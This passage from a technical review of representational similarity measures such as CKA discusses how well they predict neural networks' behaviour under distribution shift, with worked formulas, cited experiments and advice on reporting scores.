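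$$\mathrm{CAS}=\frac1c\sum_i S_{ii}-\frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}S_{ij}.$$

The score is high if the model uses similar circuits for dogs in photographs and dogs in paintings, but a different one for horses. With two categories, same-category similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 and cross-category similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 give a score of $0.75-0.25=0.5$.

The experiment covered 48 image classifiers, with four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation. Each classifier learned from three of the four styles in PACS. Banerjee and colleagues computed its circuit score from those three styles and measured its accuracy on the fourth. The Spearman correlation with that accuracy was 0.88 for the circuit score and 0.58 for CKA. On two larger sets of images, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.79 for the circuit score and 0.53 and 0.47 for CKA.

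These correlations are not comparable with those of Ding and colleagues. The circuit score compares a model with itself across styles, so it ranks models by their expected performance on a new style instead of measuring how two models differ. Banerjee and colleagues applied CKA to numerical summaries of the circuits, not to a layer's activations as is usual. The 48 classifiers range from simple networks to vision transformers, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain than among reruns of one training recipe. Validation accuracy on the three training styles already correlated at 0.73 with accuracy on the fourth, so the circuits account for the increase from 0.73 to 0.88.

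Banerjee and colleagues also offer a proof that no measure based on activations can predict out-of-distribution differences. They imagine rerouting a network's computation through different units so that its activations on the training styles stay the same, but a new style disturbs only the new route. A measure based on those activations would give both versions the same score. The proof considers only the last hidden layer. Rerouting would normally change the activations of earlier layers, so a measure that includes those layers could still detect it.

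## Representational similarity computed on shifted inputs

Researchers can run shifted inputs through both networks and compare the activations, instead of using ordinary inputs to predict what happens under a shift. The similarity score can be very different from the score the same two networks get on ordinary inputs. It is simpler to compare the networks' answers on the shifted inputs, but activations are still useful when the networks have different categories, or when the aim is to find out whether they reach the same answers using the same features.

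### Features that occur together

Consider again the network with a single unit for colour and the network with a single unit for shape. Let $c$ be the share of pictures in which the two cues conflict. If circles and squares are equally common, and so are red squares and blue circles, the two units' activations have a correlation of $1-2c$. For single units, CKA is the square of the correlation, so

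$$\mathrm{CKA}=(1-2c)^2.$$

If each network answers according to its unit, $c$ is also the share of pictures on which they disagree.

| Pictures on which the cues conflict and the networks disagree | CKA |
|---|---|
| 1% (ordinary pictures) | 0.96 |
| 25% | 0.25 |
| 50% (random colours) | 0 |
| 100% (cues always conflict) | 1 |

In the last row, one unit's activation is always the negative of the other's. Pictures that one network represents similarly are therefore also represented similarly by the other, so CKA is 1 even though the networks disagree on every picture. CKA shows the difference most clearly when a shift makes the two features vary independently. If a shift only reverses the relation between the features, CKA stays the same, and comparing the networks' answers would reveal the difference instead.

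### Isolating the features that one network uses

Photographs seldom allow features to vary independently. An image that contains a cat's tail usually contains its ears as well, so a network that recognises cats by their tails and one that recognises them by their ears will have similar activations. In *If you’ve trained one you’ve trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) synthesise images that break this link. The method has four steps:

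1. Pick a target image, such as a cat, and a seed image with a different label, such as a toucan.
2. Record the first network's activations for the target in the layer before the final classifier.
3. Starting from the seed, change the pixels step by step until the network's activations are close to the recorded ones.
4. Do this for many pairs of images, run the results through both networks, and compute CKA.

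If $f$ is the first network up to that layer and $t$ is the target, step 3 searches for an image $s$ that minimises

$$\frac{\|f(s)-f(t)\|_2}{\|f(t)\|_2}.$$

For a network that relies on tails, the result would ideally be a toucan with a cat's tail but not a cat's ears, because adding ears would not bring the activations any closer to the target's. A network that relies on ears would not respond to this image as it does to a cat, so the correlation between the two networks would disappear.

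Jones's (2022) walkthrough of the method, *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives results for nine architectures trained on ImageNet. CKA between pairs of architectures averaged 0.67 on ordinary validation images. Jones describes the similarity on the synthesised (inverted) images as "quite low" but gives no average. Each pair of networks has two scores on these images, since either network can be used to produce them.

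Adversarially trained networks were more alike, and as a network became more robust, its similarity to every other architecture increased, whether or not the other network was robust. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) independently proposed the same measure and found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. ResNets with ordinary training scored as similar mainly to other ResNets, while adversarially trained networks had high similarity scores even when their architectures differed.

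#### What the inverted images contain

The toucan with a cat's tail is an idealised example. In the examples shown in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, images inverted for standard networks look almost exactly like the seed. Images inverted for robust networks contain recognisable parts of the target, such as a fish's fins without the dark background.

For a standard network, the search finds a change that people can hardly notice, as in an adversarial example. A low score shows that the second network does not respond to the same tiny changes, which is a real difference but does not establish that one network relies on tails and the other on ears. The result for robust networks is also less surprising. Adversarial training removes much of the sensitivity to tiny changes, so the search has to add features large enough for most competent networks to respond to.

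*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* also repeats the comparison with four similarity measures and three datasets. On inverted images, similarity increased with robustness on all three datasets. On ordinary images, all four measures increased with robustness for networks trained on the full ImageNet, but only the nearest-neighbour measure increased significantly for those trained on CIFAR-10 or a 100-category subset of ImageNet.

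As robustness increased, the networks' predictions agreed more often on inverted images but less often on ordinary ones. Robust networks are usually less accurate on ordinary images, which leaves more room for disagreement. But when the researchers replaced the final classifiers of the most robust ImageNet networks with new ones trained on the same activations, agreement on ordinary images rose above that of the original networks, even though accuracy fell. This supports the earlier inference that much of the disagreement comes from the classifiers.

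#### A problem with few categories

Inversion works badly when there are only two categories. A seed with a different label then always belongs to the opposite category, so the cues conflict in every image, as in the last row of the table above. Suppose there are $C$ equally common categories, and each network has one unit per category but uses different features to recognise it. On inverted images, one network's activations follow the target's category and the other's follow the seed's. CKA is then

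$$\frac{1}{(C-1)^2},$$

which is 1 for two categories and about 0.01 for ten. The problem is negligible for ImageNet, but it rules out using the method unchanged to compare two classifiers of cats and dogs.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Even networks with random weights can have similar activations, because inputs that resemble each other tend to produce similar activations in early layers. Suppose a layer multiplies the inputs $X$ by a table $W$ of independent random weights with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the layer has $D$ units, then on average

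$$(XW)(XW)^{\mathsf T}=D\sigma^2\,XX^{\mathsf T}.$$

In a wide random layer, the table of similarities between inputs is roughly a rescaled copy of the same table for the raw inputs. CKA ignores scale, so two such layers get a high score even though neither has learned anything.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), Cui, Kumar and colleagues found this effect in ResNets. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, then compared the networks' first layers on 20 images from CIFAR-10. CKA was 0.99 between the random networks and 0.95 between the original network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, although the second pair should have much more in common.

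To correct for this, Cui and colleagues subtract the part of each network's similarity table that the inputs can explain. If $K$ is the network's table and $K^0$ the table for the raw inputs, the corrected table is

$$K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K^0,K\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle}.$$

They then remove any negative eigenvalues, since CKA's formula requires that there be none, and compute CKA as usual. The score fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. Even 0.43 may overstate the random pair's similarity, because tables without negative eigenvalues usually overlap to some extent. Two tables of pure symmetric noise would score roughly 0.36 after the same treatment.

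The correction worked best in early layers. In a larger test, Cui and colleagues tried to distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. Each trained pair contained the ImageNet network and one of 50 ResNets trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. At the fourth of eight blocks of layers, plain CKA identified none of the trained pairs when the random networks had noisy weights, and 28% when they had shuffled weights. Corrected CKA identified all of them in both cases. From the fifth block onwards, both versions identified almost none. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers really differ, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different categories.

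They also repeated the procedure of Ding and colleagues with 50 ResNets, using distances on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to predict accuracy gaps on corrupted ones. The correction raised the average Spearman correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145. The resemblance between inputs is therefore not the main reason CKA predicts these gaps so poorly, or at least removing it this way does not help much.

The correction mattered far more for a language model. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian sentences. They expected models fine-tuned on languages less like English to differ more from the pretrained model, and they measured the difference between languages by how easily a classifier could tell them apart. The Spearman correlation between model similarity and language similarity was −0.36 with plain CKA and 0.92 after the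 correction. With only four languages, a change in one language's rank could change these figures considerably, but plain CKA clearly did not follow the expected order.

#### A pixel that reveals the label

Inputs can also produce misleading similarity scores when networks rely on entirely different features. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dujmović and colleagues added to each training image a pixel whose position revealed the image's category. They compared networks trained on these images with a network trained on normal ones, using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two networks' tables of distances between inputs. The score depended on where they placed the pixels.

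For example, suppose a normal network puts cats and dogs at a distance of 1, dogs and lorries at 4, and cats and lorries at 5. Another network responds only to the pixel, and its activations for two categories are as far apart as their pixels. The table shows two ways to place the pixels.

| | Cat–dog | Dog–lorry | Cat–lorry | Rank correlation with the normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 1 | 4 | 5 | – |
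| Pixels in columns 2 (cat), 4 (dog), 12 (lorry) | 2 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Pixels in columns 2 (cat), 12 (dog), 4 (lorry) | 10 | 8 | 2 | −1 |

The second network uses the same shortcut in both cases and classifies equally well, but the similarity score drops from perfect to the lowest possible. Randomly moving the pixels in the test images would expose the shortcut whichever arrangement the network had learned, because the pixel's position would no longer match the category.

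### Does the order of scores survive a shift?

Most studies of similarity measures vary the networks and keep the inputs fixed. *Wild Comparisons* (Brown, Shapiro and colleagues, 2024) varied the inputs instead. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, changing the input distribution significantly affected both CKA and Procrustes scores. Similarity on in-distribution inputs was still significantly correlated with similarity on out-of-distribution inputs, though the strength of the correlation depended heavily on the dataset.

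These findings are compatible. If three pairs of networks have CKA scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on ordinary images and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on sketches, every score has fallen but the correlation is perfect. Ordinary images would then be enough to identify the pair that is most similar on sketches, but not to tell how similar it is there. A threshold of 0.8 for calling networks similar would also mean something different on each set. Where the correlation is weak, the order of the pairs also has to be measured on the shifted inputs.

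Cui and colleagues tested CKA on models whose correct order of similarity was known. They added increasing amounts of noise to the weights of a ResNet-18, producing six versions that should be progressively less similar to the original on any inputs. They then computed CKA on each of the 19 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and counted two neighbouring versions as correctly separated if the confidence intervals around their average scores did not overlap. CKA separated neighbouring versions in only 18% of cases, and corrected CKA in 29%. When the inputs were different samples of images from a single distribution, the figures were 65% and 80%.

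CKA might order two versions correctly on all 19 corruptions and still fail the test, if its scores vary more between corruptions than between versions. Failing the test therefore does not mean that CKA usually put the versions in the wrong order. It is better evidence that a score from foggy images should not be compared with one from blurred images. Comparing the two versions' scores within each corruption would avoid this problem.

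A benchmark by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues showed that the ranking of the similarity measures is also unstable. The measure that best predicted differences in output probabilities on average compares each input's nearest neighbours in the two networks, but its rank varied from 1 to 18 depending on the model and dataset.

#### A few unusual inputs

Even a few shifted inputs can change a similarity score substantially. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues reports that Davari and colleagues took two identical sets of activations and moved the activations of a single input in one set. This lowered CKA almost to zero, although the categories remained just as easy to separate. A shifted image that produces extreme activations in one network could have the same effect.

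Scoring each input separately makes such cases visible. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) uses such a measure to compare networks that differ only in their random initial weights. The researchers altered 10% of the test images, and for several types of alteration, these images had lower similarity scores than the rest. This fits the expectation that such networks differ most on inputs unlike their training data, and it shows the difference in their activations, not just their answers.

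### How many inputs for a layer of a given width?

A small input set can make unrelated networks appear similar. Suppose two layers each have $D$ units, and all activations are independent random numbers. With $N$ inputs, the expected value of CKA is approximately

$$\frac{D}{N+D}.$$

The reason is that the diagonal of each similarity table compares every input with itself. Those entries are large and positive in both tables, and with few inputs they make up much of the total. For layers with 2,048 units, the formula gives these scores:

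| Number of inputs | CKA between unrelated layers |
|---|---|
| 160 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 |

Real units are correlated, so the inflation is usually smaller. To account for this, $D$ in the formula should be the effective number of directions, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the layer's independent directions. A shift can change this number, so the inflation may differ between ordinary and shifted inputs even when both sets are the same size. Shifted sets are also often much smaller. For example, the silhouette set of Geirhos and colleagues has 160 images. Cui and colleagues' similarity score of 0.99 came from only 20 images, so inflation may account for some of it.

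Other measures also depend on the number of inputs. CCA fails on layers with more units than inputs, and Kornblith and colleagues proved that every measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations has the same problem. Williams and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks using an angular version of Procrustes distance. According to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, the networks appeared less similar as the number of inputs grew relative to the layer's width, until the score levelled off. In the survey's simulation with 1,000 inputs and a fixed amount of noise, the average Procrustes distance grew with the number of units until there were 1,000 units, so distances from layers of different widths are hard to compare.

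One remedy for CKA is a debiased estimate that leaves out the diagonal. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a LessWrong post, applies it to language models with roughly one to three billion parameters. The highest score between Llama-1B and Pythia-1.4B, which both have layers of 2,048 units, was only 0.208. The post also describes a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues that re-examined the claim that different models converge on a shared representation. Much of the apparent convergence disappeared when they calibrated the scores by randomly permuting the data.

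### Reporting a similarity score

A similarity score should be reported with the source and number of inputs and the width of the layer. The score after shuffling the order of the inputs for one network is also worth reporting, because shuffling removes any real correspondence and shows how much similarity to expect by chance. As with disagreement, the similarity between two runs of the same training recipe provides a baseline.

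Similarity scores from more than one distribution are more informative than a single score. In one test from their benchmark, for example, Klabunde and colleagues check whether similarity measures can distinguish networks trained with different amounts of data augmentation. They use only unaugmented test data, so the test cannot show whether augmented inputs would make the networks easier to tell apart. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compares 19 vision models on 20 datasets, and separates shifted images that keep the ImageNet labels from datasets that introduce new labels and tasks.

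Researchers should also compute the scores separately for each distribution, since combining the inputs can create similarity that neither set has on its own. Suppose each of two networks has a unit that outputs +2 for photographs and −2 for drawings, and a second unit that outputs +1 or −1 depending on some feature of the image. If the two networks' second units respond to unrelated features, CKA is 0 on photographs alone and 0 on drawings alone. On an equal mixture of the two it is

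$$\frac{2^4}{2^4+1}=0.94,$$

because both networks distinguish photographs from drawings.
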